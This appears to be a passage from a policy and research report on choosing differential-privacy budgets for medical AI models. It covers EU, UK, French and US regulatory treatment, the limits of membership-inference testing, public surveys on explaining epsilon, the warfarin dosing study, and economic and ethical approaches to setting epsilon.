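If the formal guarantee is weak, a hospital has to rely on attack tests, and the EDPB does not explain how to design them. Brännvall and colleagues show that these tests can miss small leaks. If an attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 and the hospital runs it on 1,000 patients from the training data, chance alone would produce about one flag. They calculate that the result stands out from chance only at four or more flags. Even if the attack catches every exposed patient, the test reliably detects a leak only when about seven of the 1,000 are exposed. If the attack catches half of them, about 13 must be exposed.

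A hospital could therefore pass such a test even with several patients exposed, although the law requires the risk to each patient to be insignificant. Brännvall and colleagues want authorities to treat these tests like laboratory measurements. The tester would first try the method on cases where the leakage is known, then report the smallest leak the method can detect.

They also discuss when a hospital can skip testing. In one scenario, a hospital releases a simple regression model with a handful of coefficients, trained on data from several thousand patients, and argues that its documentation is enough. That seems reasonable for such a small model, but the board has not confirmed it.

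The British and French authorities also don't specify a value for epsilon. The UK Information Commissioner's Office asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", whom Brännvall and colleagues describe as reasonably competent and able to use public resources. Such an intruder would rarely have a patient's exact scan, which most membership attacks need. The EDPB's wider list of possible attackers includes colleagues, rogue employees and cybercriminals, so a model could more easily pass the British test than the European one.

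The French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance in July 2025 on deciding whether the GDPR applies to a model. The CNIL recommends attack tests, and it accepts that a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is not anonymous, provided that access limits and filters make extraction sufficiently unlikely. This helps a hospital that only lets users query its model, but not one that publishes the model's parameters.

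### A definition that may change

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would redefine personal data so that information is personal only for organisations that can identify the person. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers to reject this change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, deleted this change in a compromise text of May 21. In June the proposal was still before the Council.

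Even without the test, the definition would still depend on who holds the data, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The board's draft follows that ruling. The dispute could affect a model shared with one company under strict controls, but it hardly affects a model that a hospital publishes, because anyone can obtain it.

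Another part of the package would let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, stops being personal. The two regulators opposed that too, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Commission could one day use this power to set a numerical standard for records, though the standard would not apply directly to trained models.

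### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that will give researchers and companies access to health records for purposes including training AI. Most of its rules on this secondary use apply from March 2029. Users will need a permit and will work inside a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they cannot freely copy data. Brännvall and colleagues explain that a public body must review each download so that only non-personal data leaves.

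The regulation sets no ε, so whether a model trained in such an environment is anonymous is as open a question as it is for any other model. But the review is well timed, because the training records are still available and the reviewer knows whose data the model used. Finland's health data authority, Findata, already asks applicants to complete a questionnaire before a model leaves its environment, and one of the many questions is about attack testing. Practice elsewhere is less developed. Brännvall and colleagues cite interviews covering twenty secure environments that found no guidelines or mature tools for checking models.

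### HIPAA's two routes

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use identifiable health information. Its Privacy Rule offers two ways to de-identify data.

Under the safe harbor route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates, record numbers and full-face photographs. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone is "very small". The health department's guidance sets no universal numerical threshold for "very small".

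The HIPAA Privacy Rule dates from 2000 and mentions neither trained models nor differential privacy. It often does not apply to training, because HIPAA does not protect records that a hospital has already de-identified. A model trained on those records can still leak information about them. Attackers have identified which de-identified discharge summaries were in a model's training data, but HIPAA does not require hospitals to check for this.

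If the hospital trains on identifiable records, it is unclear whether HIPAA covers the resulting model. HIPAA protects health information in any form, including the fact that a named person was a patient, but a file of parameters does not look like information about anyone. A model that reproduces a patient's notes would be hard to defend. The case is less clear if the model reveals only that a person's records were in the training data.

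Safe harbor works poorly for models because a file of parameters usually contains none of the 18 identifiers in readable form, so it could pass however much patient information it leaks. The condition about actual knowledge also discourages audits, since a hospital that finds its model exposes patients may lose the safe harbor. Expert determination suits differential privacy better because the expert can consider who will receive the model and what they already know, and a small ε limits what those recipients could learn.

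### When noise makes a medical device worse

A model sold for diagnosis is usually a medical device, and regulators judge it mainly on how well it works. Under US law, they weigh its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. That comparison does not include the privacy of the people in the training data. Companies bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the noise added for privacy made a new model miss more tumours than the existing device does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse to clear it.

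Good average accuracy may not be enough for the FDA, which asked manufacturers in draft guidance from January 2025 to report how AI devices perform in relevant groups of patients. This would be a problem for the privately trained CT model from Munich at its strictest privacy budget, where it was much less accurate for one age group than for the rest.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, taking into account the state of the art. The independent body that certifies the device could ask why the manufacturer chose ε = 1 if a model trained at ε = 8 would have detected more disease. The manufacturer may be able to answer easily for a well-pretrained chest X-ray model, but may have no convincing answer for a model trained on a few hundred scans of a rare disease.

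One article of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to resist attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not specify how to balance the two requirements. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay the duties for high-risk systems, and that the duties now apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

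These regulators assess the device a company submits and don't automatically compare it with a version trained without noise. A private model that meets its stated performance can pass. Regulators are most likely to object when the accuracy loss is large, falls on one group, or would shrink a lot at a slightly higher epsilon.

### One hospital, two models

Suppose a hospital wants to publish online the parameters of two chest X-ray models it trained, one at ε = 8 and the other at ε = 10⁹. Both privacy budgets are per patient, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

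| Rules | ε = 8 | ε = 10⁹ | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines (voluntary) | Slightly below the level that draws a warning | Far above it | Which ε is small enough |
| GDPR | The guarantee is useful evidence, but the hospital still needs attack tests | The case rests on attack tests and documentation | How large a change in belief is "significant" |
| European Health Data Space, if the hospital trained in a secure environment | A public body checks that the model is not personal data | The same check, with no useful guarantee | How reviewers should test models |
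| HIPAA | An expert can use the guarantee alongside tests | An expert has to rely on tests | Whether parameters are health information at all |
| Device rules, if someone sells the model for diagnosis | The seller may have to justify lost accuracy | There is probably little loss to justify | Whether privacy can excuse lower accuracy |

The guarantee at ε = 8 is stronger than it looks from the number alone. If the noise in the whole run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, an attacker who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 can detect any given patient, however unusual, at most about 8% of the time. But when the attack flags someone, a prior suspicion of 1% rises to about 44%. An authority could reasonably disagree with the hospital about whether that increase is insignificant.

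At ε = 10⁹ there is no comparable limit. The hospital could cite experiments in which noise this weak stopped a reconstruction attack, but the EDPB would treat those experiments as evidence about that attack only. The hospital would also need membership inference results for its own model, including results for the most exposed patients.

Publishing the models makes the difference between them more important, because the hospital cannot recall copies that others have made. The EDPB says that anonymous data becomes personal again if better techniques make identification likely enough. If the software is correct, a new attack cannot break the limit at ε = 8, but it could overturn the whole case for the other model.

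Both models would be easier to defend if their parameters stayed private and users could only send queries. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one. However, query limits have weaknesses. Brännvall and colleagues cite an AI company that found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts extracting answers from its models.

If all the patients had been treated for cancer, it would be hard to call even the model at ε = 8 anonymous based on its privacy guarantee alone.

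### Should the law set a ceiling?

A legal maximum for ε would be easy to state and check. Small hospitals would not have to hire specialists to argue about what "insignificant" means, and authorities would not have to assess every model from the beginning. A maximum would also stop developers from citing one another's ever larger values of ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the concern that developers may use the name "differential privacy" to suggest a guarantee that a large ε does not give. But it finds no clear cut-off for a small ε, and questions whether any value above 0 has a clear interpretation. Supporters of a maximum would therefore have to choose a number with little agreement on what it should be.

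A ceiling on ε alone would also be easy to evade. A developer could calculate ε per image rather than per patient, or leave the privacy loss from trial runs out of the total. Even honest developers could get different values of ε for the same model, depending on which privacy accountant they used.

The larger difficulty is that one ε means different risks against different attackers. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose setting a limit on what an attacker may come to believe and converting it into ε. If p is the probability the attacker starts with and q is the highest one allowed afterwards, the odds formula gives, ignoring δ,

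ε = ln[q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p].

Suppose a law required that nobody become more than 5% sure that a patient was in the data. The highest acceptable ε would be about 6.3 for a stranger who was 0.01% sure beforehand, 1.7 for someone who was 1% sure, and 0.2 for someone who was 4% sure. It would be more sensible for a law to set the acceptable risk than to set ε, but it would then have to specify which attackers count.

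A badly written limit on ε could reduce privacy. A hospital that added weak noise and reported ε = 10⁹ would break the law, while one that trained without noise would have no ε to report and would not exceed the limit, even though the first hospital's model might protect patients' data better. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to require differential privacy for every medical model, and hospitals with small datasets might then be unable to build models accurate enough to satisfy device regulators.

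Disclosure is a milder alternative. *We Need a Standard* proposes a privacy label that would describe a system's guarantee in a common format. The label would let outsiders compare systems but would not show whether a hospital's model is lawful.

Authorities could avoid most of these problems by presuming that a model is anonymous if its developer proves a small patient-level ε with a specified δ and counts every training run toward ε, including any pretraining on patient data. Evidence to the contrary would override the presumption. Hospitals that cannot meet the limit could still release a model, but they would have to show through testing that it is safe, as every hospital must now. The limit would still be partly arbitrary, but a mistake in setting it would do less harm than under a ban, because a hospital above the limit could still show that its model is safe.

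## What patients, the public and experts say when asked

Health data laws describe acceptable risk in words such as "insignificant" and don't set a number. Researchers have tried to learn what risk people would accept, mostly through online surveys about hypothetical situations. These surveys suggest that people care about leaks and respond to ε when it is explained well. They are weaker evidence about medicine because few involve health data and most recruited the general public, not patients. A brief search of PubMed and arXiv found no study that asked patients to choose between a stated ε and a stated loss of diagnostic accuracy.

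### The leaks people worry about

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half imagined that their doctor had asked them to share their medical records with a non-profit research organisation, and the other half imagined sharing their salary with a campaign for pay transparency.

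In the first of two surveys, 1,216 people chose which possible leaks they would want to understand before deciding whether to share their data. About 60% chose disclosure to another organisation, 55% disclosure to the organisation collecting the data, 52% hacking, and 41% leaks through published charts. The researchers then told respondents the size of the risks they had chosen. Among people worried about hacking, those told there was no risk had nearly three times the odds of agreeing to share as those told the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. For leaks through charts, the stated risk made no detectable difference.

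This makes it harder for a hospital to reassure patients with differential privacy. Private training limits what someone can learn about patients from the finished model, but the hospital still holds the real records, and a hacker could steal them. Of the leaks in the survey, published charts are the most similar to a trained model, and they worried fewer people than hacking did. But if the hospital gives the model to a company, a patient might see that as sharing data with another organisation, which was the most common worry. The survey did not ask about AI models, so it does not show which comparison patients would make.

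A survey asked 846 adults in China about giving health information to a language model during a medical consultation. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that people's acceptance depended strongly on consent and confidentiality, and fell sharply if the recipient would store the information or pass it on.

### Descriptions without a number

For their second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic work, and condensed them into six short ones. None mentioned a value of ε. They showed each of 1,208 new respondents either one of the six or no description.

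Every description made people expect more protection against at least one kind of leak. The statement that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" had the strongest effect. It multiplied by about 2.6 the odds of believing that a hacker could not learn their information. That belief is wrong when an organisation stores the original records, as a hospital does. For organisations that store records this way, respondents were right about only around half of the six possible leaks.

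None of the descriptions significantly changed willingness to share, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 170 people. For the most successful description, the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of sharing to more than a doubling. People were less willing to share medical records than salaries, whichever description they saw.

The earlier study that Cummings and colleagues tried to replicate was more encouraging. In it, Xiong and colleagues found that the promise of differential privacy made people more willing to give a health app sensitive details such as their current medication. But they showed the description a second time to anyone who misunderstood it and excluded those who still got it wrong, so their result applies to people who understood the promise. A hospital that puts a paragraph about privacy in a consent form should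 expect a result closer to that of Cummings and colleagues.

### Explaining ε with numbers

*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that people learn nothing from hearing that a system is differentially private unless they are also told its ε and how to interpret it. Two experiments tested possible interpretations of ε.

Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, borrowed formats doctors use to explain treatment risks. They converted ε into the highest chance that an attacker starting from even odds would guess correctly, which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1. The 343 American participants imagined that the operator of a ride-sharing app wanted to pass their travel data to a local authority. Each saw one of seven privacy notices. Six gave the risk as a percentage or as "26 out of 50", sometimes with extra context, and one described differential privacy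 without numbers.

Participants answered an average of 1.74 out of four true-or-false questions correctly, fewer than the two expected from guessing. Including numbers in the notice did not significantly change these scores, but people who saw the notice without numbers were more confident. They rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 to 5.1 for the other notices, though only the largest of these differences was statistically significant. People who were poor with numbers also seemed to overestimate how much they understood.

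One notice stated that at most 52% of statistics would reveal whether the person had visited a location. A coin toss would already be right 50% of the time, but the figure sounds alarming without that context. Two of the notices included the comparison, and readers of one of these had the highest average score on the questions and the lowest confidence, although the difference in scores could be due to chance. The experiment used only one value of ε and did not test whether people understood how large the risk was, so it cannot show whether they would react to a weaker guarantee.

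Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, did vary ε. They asked 963 people in the United States to imagine giving negative feedback about a manager who might retaliate. The manager would see only a noisy count of the negative answers, but already knew that everyone else on the team was satisfied. One explanation compared the employee's two options:

| ε | Reports out of 100 that point to the employee if they stay out | If they take part |
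|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some respondents read these odds as text, and others also saw a grid of 100 icons. A third group saw five examples of the noisy report for each choice. People shown either version of the odds did much better on two questions about the risk than those shown the examples. They were also more likely to feel that they had enough information than people given a standard description without ε, but they felt no surer that they understood the protection.

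People were more willing to share when the explanation included ε, and less willing as ε rose. Each one-unit increase in ε reduced the odds of sharing by about 19%, so the odds at ε = 4 were less than half those at ε = 0.1. This is the best evidence that ordinary people can take ε into account. But people who saw example reports understood the risk least and were the most willing to share. A hospital that judged its consent form by how many patients signed could therefore choose the explanation that informs them least.

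The scenario was a single workplace survey, and Nanayakkara and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other settings. Their respondents were also younger and better educated than the US population. Older people, who are the patients in many clinical datasets, reported slightly less confidence in their understanding.

### One epsilon in a sentence for patients

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on cancer patients' scans, with ε = 1 for each patient and δ = 10⁻⁵. To explain this guarantee, it has to choose how to convert ε into a probability. The table shows how often the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, could correctly guess whether a patient took part.

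| ε | Worst-case formula | One count with Laplace noise | One release with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | over 99% | 99% | 80% |

The first column of probabilities uses the conversion of Franzen and colleagues. The second uses the method of Nanayakkara and colleagues, which for a simple count gives 1 − ½e^(−ε/2). The third assumes the kind of noise DP-SGD adds, with δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 3, a patient could hear 95%, 89% or 64%, each correct under its own assumptions. To compare two hospitals, a patient would need both to use the same conversion.

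For the cancer model, the last column is the most suitable if the whole training run behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise. The hospital could then write:

> Suppose someone has a copy of your scan and thinks there is a 50% chance that you were in this cancer study. If you stay out, about 45 out of 100 possible versions of our model could lead that person to think you took part. If you take part, about 55 out of 100 could.

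A patient can judge this explanation without knowing what ε is. It gives the risks of taking part and of staying out with the same denominator, as research on medical risk communication recommends. The hospital should still test it, since people may be confused by the idea of 100 possible models when they know that the hospital will release only one.

The wording omits several limits of the figures. They are averages, and a few of the possible models would reveal more. They apply only to someone who starts at 50%. If the hospital trains a second model on the same patients, the figures no longer describe their total exposure. The wording also omits what an insurer or employer might do with the information, the risk that somebody steals the original scans, and how many diagnoses the noise would make worse.

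Shorter explanations leave out more information. Pathiraja and Reiter suggest telling participants how many times higher the odds of exposure could become if they join a study. At ε = 1, the odds could become at most 2.7 times as high, but a patient would probably feel differently about that if the starting chance were 1 in 10,000 than if it were 50%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) proposes telling non-technical readers that a knowledgeable attacker's beliefs about their presence in the data can, with high probability, change by only "a set, pre-determined amount". This is easy to read but doesn't give the amount, which a patient deciding whether to take part would want to know.

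### What experts would put on a label

For *We Need a Standard*, researchers at the University of Vermont interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy between May and August 2024. They asked what a privacy label should contain and who needs to see each fact. The table counts both "very important" and "somewhat important" as "yes". The totals vary because not every expert discussed every item.

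| Fact | For the general public | For analysts and technical users |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 yes, 2 no | 9 yes, 1 no |
| Unit of privacy | 6 yes, 2 no | 7 yes |
| Where the noise is added and who holds the original data | 3 yes | 3 yes |
| Results of test attacks | 2 yes | 2 yes |
| Accuracy of the results | 2 yes, 3 no | 5 yes |
| δ | 1 yes, 2 no | 3 yes |
| Method of adding noise | 4 no | 4 yes |
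| Settings such as the clipping length | 4 no | 4 yes |

Most of the experts would show ε to the public, but only four called it very important for that audience. Supporters regarded it as the core of the guarantee. The two who would leave it out thought it was too technical. One of them would not show it to analysts either, and said such parameters are "close to useless" in practice because the values are often too large to be comforting. Some supporters worried that people would compare ε values without noticing differences in what they cover.

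Several experts suggested replacing ε with a colour or a grade, like the letters on an energy label. That would be easier to read, but somebody would have to decide where each grade begins, and the experts disagreed about which values are acceptable. Five considered ε of 4 or less common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for data with many variables.

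The experts also disagreed about whether the public label should mention accuracy. Two thought the public cares about it, and one of them said it influences how people feel about sharing their data. She also feared that organisations could use it to pressure people into accepting weaker privacy. The three who would leave accuracy off the label mostly saw it as a concern for technical users. Their position is harder to defend for a diagnostic model, because patients may later depend on its results.

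The two experts who discussed test attacks thought the public would find them easier to understand than an abstract guarantee. One warned that such tests often report average performance and can understate the worst cases.

Ten experts liked a label with a simple first layer and technical details underneath, although the interviewers had proposed this design themselves. The experts came mainly from the researchers' professional network and the OpenDP mailing list, and most worked in data science, engineering or academic research. They agreed that nobody yet knows how best to explain these facts to the general public. The interviews can therefore help decide what a hospital should disclose, but they cannot show what patients would understand.

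### Trading privacy against better care

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from these choices how much people value each feature. Having to choose makes it harder for respondents to ask for both perfect privacy and perfect accuracy.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 who were eligible for breast screening. Two-thirds had attended screening, but only 5% had ever had breast cancer, so most answered as potential users of the service, not as cancer patients. Participants chose between screening programmes that differed in the AI's role, accuracy and ownership, how well its training data represented women, how the programme used their data, and the wait for results.

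Accuracy, expressed as the percentage of radiologists that the AI outperformed, mattered a great deal to respondents, and privacy was the only feature with no significant effect. Respondents did not mind whether the programme used their data only for their own care, also for research, or also to improve the AI. The statistical uncertainty allows for a small average dislike of such reuse, equivalent to at most roughly 4 percentage points of accuracy. Respondents disliked ownership by an international company that profits from the AI, compared with ownership by the Australian health department, more than they liked an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 100%.

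The survey described any reused data as "non-identifiable", an assurance that membership attacks cast doubt on. None of the options mentioned a risk that the AI could reveal who was in its training data, so the results don't show that patients would accept a large ε in return for accuracy. Averages also hide strong disagreement. Pearce and colleagues found that 40% of respondents cared most about accuracy, while 42% were strongly against AI.

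Other choice experiments also suggest that performance matters. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies published up to March 2026. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses it compared. But 16 of the studies asked the general public, and only five asked patients (the review counts the Australian screening study as one of these). Healthy people may underestimate how much they would value an accurate diagnosis, or secrecy about an illness, if they became ill.

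Researchers have also applied the method to privacy. Calero Valdez and Ziefle asked people to weigh privacy against benefit in health recommender systems, which use personal data to suggest health advice or services. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) varied ε directly to study how comfortable people would be sharing text that software had rewritten to protect their privacy. Neither study covered missed diagnoses.

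For now, a hospital has to rely on indirect evidence. Choice experiments suggest that people would resist a large loss of accuracy, and the workplace survey suggests that they would object to a large ε if they understood it. The studies used different scales and respondents, so a hospital cannot combine their results to work out how many missed diagnoses people would accept for a given gain in privacy.

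Researchers could study this directly. A survey could show people diagnostic errors, such as the extra missed cases and false alarms of the privately trained chest X-ray model, beside the 45 and 55 out of 100 in the hospital's sentence, then repeat the choice at a looser privacy budget. The X-ray guarantee covered single images, so the researchers would first need accuracy figures for a model that protects whole patients. They should ask both the people whose records would train the model and the people whose scans it would read.

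## Ethical and economic arguments for choosing epsilon

Until researchers survey patients on how they weigh missed diagnoses against a stated ε, someone has to make that trade-off on their behalf. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to do so. The starkest medical example of the trade-off is a 2014 simulation in which privacy protection appeared to cause deaths.

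### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner that prevents strokes. The dose must be high enough to stop clots without causing bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes. Researchers had published a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and medical history. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tested whether such a formula reveals patients' genes and whether differential privacy could safely prevent this. They trained one on 2,644 patients and tested it on 853 others.

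The attacker knows the formula, a patient's stable warfarin dose and some background details, and wants to know which of three variants of the VKORC1 gene the patient has. For each variant, the attacker lists the possible patients who fit the known details and runs each one through the formula. Patients whose predicted dose is close to the real one count for more, and the attacker guesses the variant with the largest total. These guesses were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guesses based only on how common each variant is. For the second gene, the attack did no better than guessing from how common the variants are.

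Fredrikson and colleagues then trained private versions at five budgets from ε = 0.25 to 100. Their main method adds noise to the error function before minimizing it. At ε = 1 or less, the attack no longer predicted the gene accurately.

They simulated a clinical trial to see how the noise would affect patients. The trial compared three ways of choosing the first doses: a standard 10 mg a day, the ordinary formula and a private formula. A mathematical model of the body predicted each patient's clotting over 90 days, with the usual dose adjustments. They then used published data on clotting to estimate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

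At budgets up to ε = 5, private formulas raised these risks by as much as 26% compared with the standard dose. At ε = 20 and above, they seemed to reduce strokes and deaths, but the attack worked again. "We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*.

A clinic using a strictly private formula would have done worse than one giving patients the standard dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes.

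### Learning about one patient from others

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, object that the attack hardly breached participants' privacy. It was only about 3 percentage points more accurate on patients in the training data than on those held out for testing (Fredrikson and colleagues give 4 points). The formula was not fitted to the held-out patients' records, so most of the attacker's gain came from the biological fact that people with certain variants need smaller doses. A patient could not have avoided the inference by refusing to take part.

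*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a reply by specialists in differential privacy and cryptography to a study of the 2020 US census, defends the same principle. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if any change in what people believe about someone counted as a breach, even finding the link between smoking and cancer would be one.

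Francis and Wagner think the Census Bureau made this mistake when it redesigned its privacy protection in response to an attack on its older tables. Given perfect background data, 75% of the attack's predictions of race and ethnicity were right. Assuming that everyone on a block belongs to the block's majority is equally accurate and covers far more people. A later attack was 95% accurate, but only for about 1% of the population.

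Han and Wang disagree in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, pointing out that differential privacy assumes it is acceptable to learn about one person from other people's records, although accurate inferences can disclose private information. For example, a woman whose employer infers her genetic traits may feel that her privacy was violated even if the employer used only other people's data.

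Her complaint is reasonable, but differential privacy is a poor remedy for it. Noise can block the inference only by obscuring the link between gene and dose, and the formula needs that link to work. Keeping her dose confidential, or forbidding employers to act on such inferences, would help her without giving anyone a worse dose.

### What better training changed

A year later, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data with a better method (*Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, 2015). They fitted the formula with a penalty that stops any one patient from shifting it far, then added noise to the finished coefficients. At ε = 0.2, the average squared error in the dose was 1.8, compared with 22.6 for the 2014 method. That version was tuned on the raw data, but one without such tuning was almost as accurate. The formula remained accurate at ε = 0.1, and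 the simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were much lower than with the 2014 method.

The attack also improved. At ε = 0.2, it identified the gene variant in 45% of test patients, compared with 35% under the 2014 method. None of those patients were in the training data, so the attack improved because the formula described the biology better, not because it leaked their records.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) looked instead at what the trained formula reveals about the gene of a patient in the training data. A modest amount of noise kept the attacker's advantage fairly low and increased the dosing error only moderately.

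The harm in the 2014 simulation therefore came largely from a crude training method. A formula with 14 inputs is much easier to train privately than an imaging network, so the improvement is weak evidence about scans. The study's design is still worth copying because it measured the effect of lost accuracy on strokes and deaths, while the later imaging studies measured only test scores. The study also shows why a hospital should decide which harm it wants to prevent before it gives up any accuracy, since a smaller ε may not help at all against inference from population patterns.

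### A social choice

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan studied how organisations choose ε and found no clear consensus on the value or on how to approach the question. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats the choice as a problem of dividing a scarce resource. A statistical agency can use its data to provide more accuracy or more privacy. Both are public goods, because everybody uses the same statistics and everybody in the data gets the same ε. The agency should keep lowering ε until the harm from a little less accuracy equals the benefit of a little more privacy, both summed over the whole population.

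Their example is US federal funding for disadvantaged pupils, which depends on the number of eligible children in each of about 13,000 school districts. Noise in those counts sends money to the wrong districts. They price privacy loss at $1,400 per child for each unit of ε, based on the average cost of identity theft. The best budget is then

ε = 2.52 × η^(−1/3),

where η is the weight society gives to privacy relative to accurate funding.

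| ε | Reason for choosing it | Typical funding error per district | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Privacy advocates' usual advice | $63,000 | $18 |
| 2.52 | Equal weight for privacy and accuracy | $2,509 | 70 cents |
| 4.74 | More weight for accuracy, which affects the whole population | $1,334 | 38 cents |

Because of the cube root, people who disagree widely about values can still arrive at similar budgets. Someone who gives privacy eight times as much weight as accuracy would only halve ε, from 2.52 to 1.26.

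The prices are rough, however. Charging $1,400 per unit of ε overstates the harm because it assumes that identity theft is certain. But the model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to ε, while the worst-case limit behind it grows with e^ε − 1, which is 113 at ε = 4.74. Abowd and Schmutte say that they need better measures of what people would give up for privacy and accuracy.

A hospital could use the same reasoning without assigning a monetary value to everything. It could measure accuracy at several privacy budgets, plot the results, and ask a committee at what point further accuracy no longer justifies the loss of privacy. The Census Bureau did something similar in an early project, according to *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022). A specialist drew graphs of accuracy against ε, and the value chosen was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy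 had envisioned.

Some medical models are closer to public goods than others. When a hospital publishes a model for anyone to use, the benefits spread as widely as those of a census, but if a company sells the model, the patients whose records trained it may never be able to use it.

### Prices and votes

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, balance the analyst's need for accurate results against the interests of the person deciding whether to contribute data. Abowd and Schmutte give the limit that makes it possible to put a price on the harm. If a person's expected loss from future events is E when their record is left out, taking part can add at most (e^ε − 1) × E to that loss, assuming δ = 0.

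Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 because an employer learns of an illness from a source other than the study, so the expected loss E is $100. Taking part could add at most about $10.50 to that expected loss at ε = 0.1 and $172 at ε = 1. A study with 1,000 such patients could compensate all of them for about $172,000 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the formula gives about $298,000 per patient, which is far more than the $10,000 at stake and therefore no longer a useful limit.

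Abowd and Schmutte object that this approach leaves out everyone outside the transaction who benefits from the results. It also assumes that people can refuse. *Choosing Epsilon for Privacy as a Service* (2019) warns that participants and analysts will both exaggerate their needs if doing so costs them nothing. In medicine, compensation could also shift the risk onto poorer patients, who may accept $172 because they need the money.

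In *Epsilon Voting*, Kohli and Laskowski (2018) propose letting people vote on ε. If a hospital averages the votes, a patient who wants ε = 2 can vote for 0.01 to pull the average down. If it uses the median, patients gain nothing by exaggerating, at least if they prefer values closer to their favourite. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. If 900 patients with common conditions want ε = 8 and 100 patients with a stigmatized disease want ε = 1, the result is 8, even if the smaller group cares much more about the outcome.

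The hospital would also have to decide who may vote. Patients in the training data have reason to want a small ε, while future patients have more reason to want accuracy, so limiting the vote to either group would largely determine the result.

### Whether the information belongs there

According to the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits the setting it came from. Cyffers lists five things to consider: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Even public information can flow in ways that don't suit its original setting. For example, people may feel violated if a language model memorizes the contact details in their patent and these later appear in targeted advertising.

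A patient gives a hospital a chest scan so that a radiologist can read it. Using the scan to train a model that helps the hospital's other patients changes the purpose, but the recipient and the broader aim of medical care stay much the same. Selling the model to a life insurer changes the recipient and the aim as well. The same ε could apply in both cases, so we cannot tell from ε which use is acceptable.

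The task matters too. In another of Cyffers's examples, a developer could use the same conversations to train a useful model that predicts the next word or an intrusive one that predicts whether each speaker has a mental illness.

This theory does not produce a value for ε. It is most useful early, while a hospital can still rule out a recipient or a purpose. Social choice, prices and votes can help set the privacy budget for the remaining uses.

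### A worked decision

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen for a disease, and 1,000 of the patients screened each year have it. Strict differential privacy would reduce the model's sensitivity, the share of those cases it catches, by 2 percentage points, so it would miss 20 more cases a year. Without differential privacy, 100 patients in the training data would be highly vulnerable to an attack on the model. The hospital estimates a 10% chance of an attack each year, which gives an expected 10 exposures a year.

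If the strict budget prevents all of them, the hospital gives up 20 diagnoses to prevent 10 exposures. Differential privacy is worth it only if one exposure is more than twice as bad as one missed case. In general, the break-even weight is

missed cases ÷ (chance of attack × exposed patients).

An exposure would have to be 20 times as bad as a missed case if the chance of attack were 1%, but only 0.4 times as bad if it were 50%. The estimated chance of attack may therefore matter more than any technical setting, and hospitals have little evidence for estimating it.

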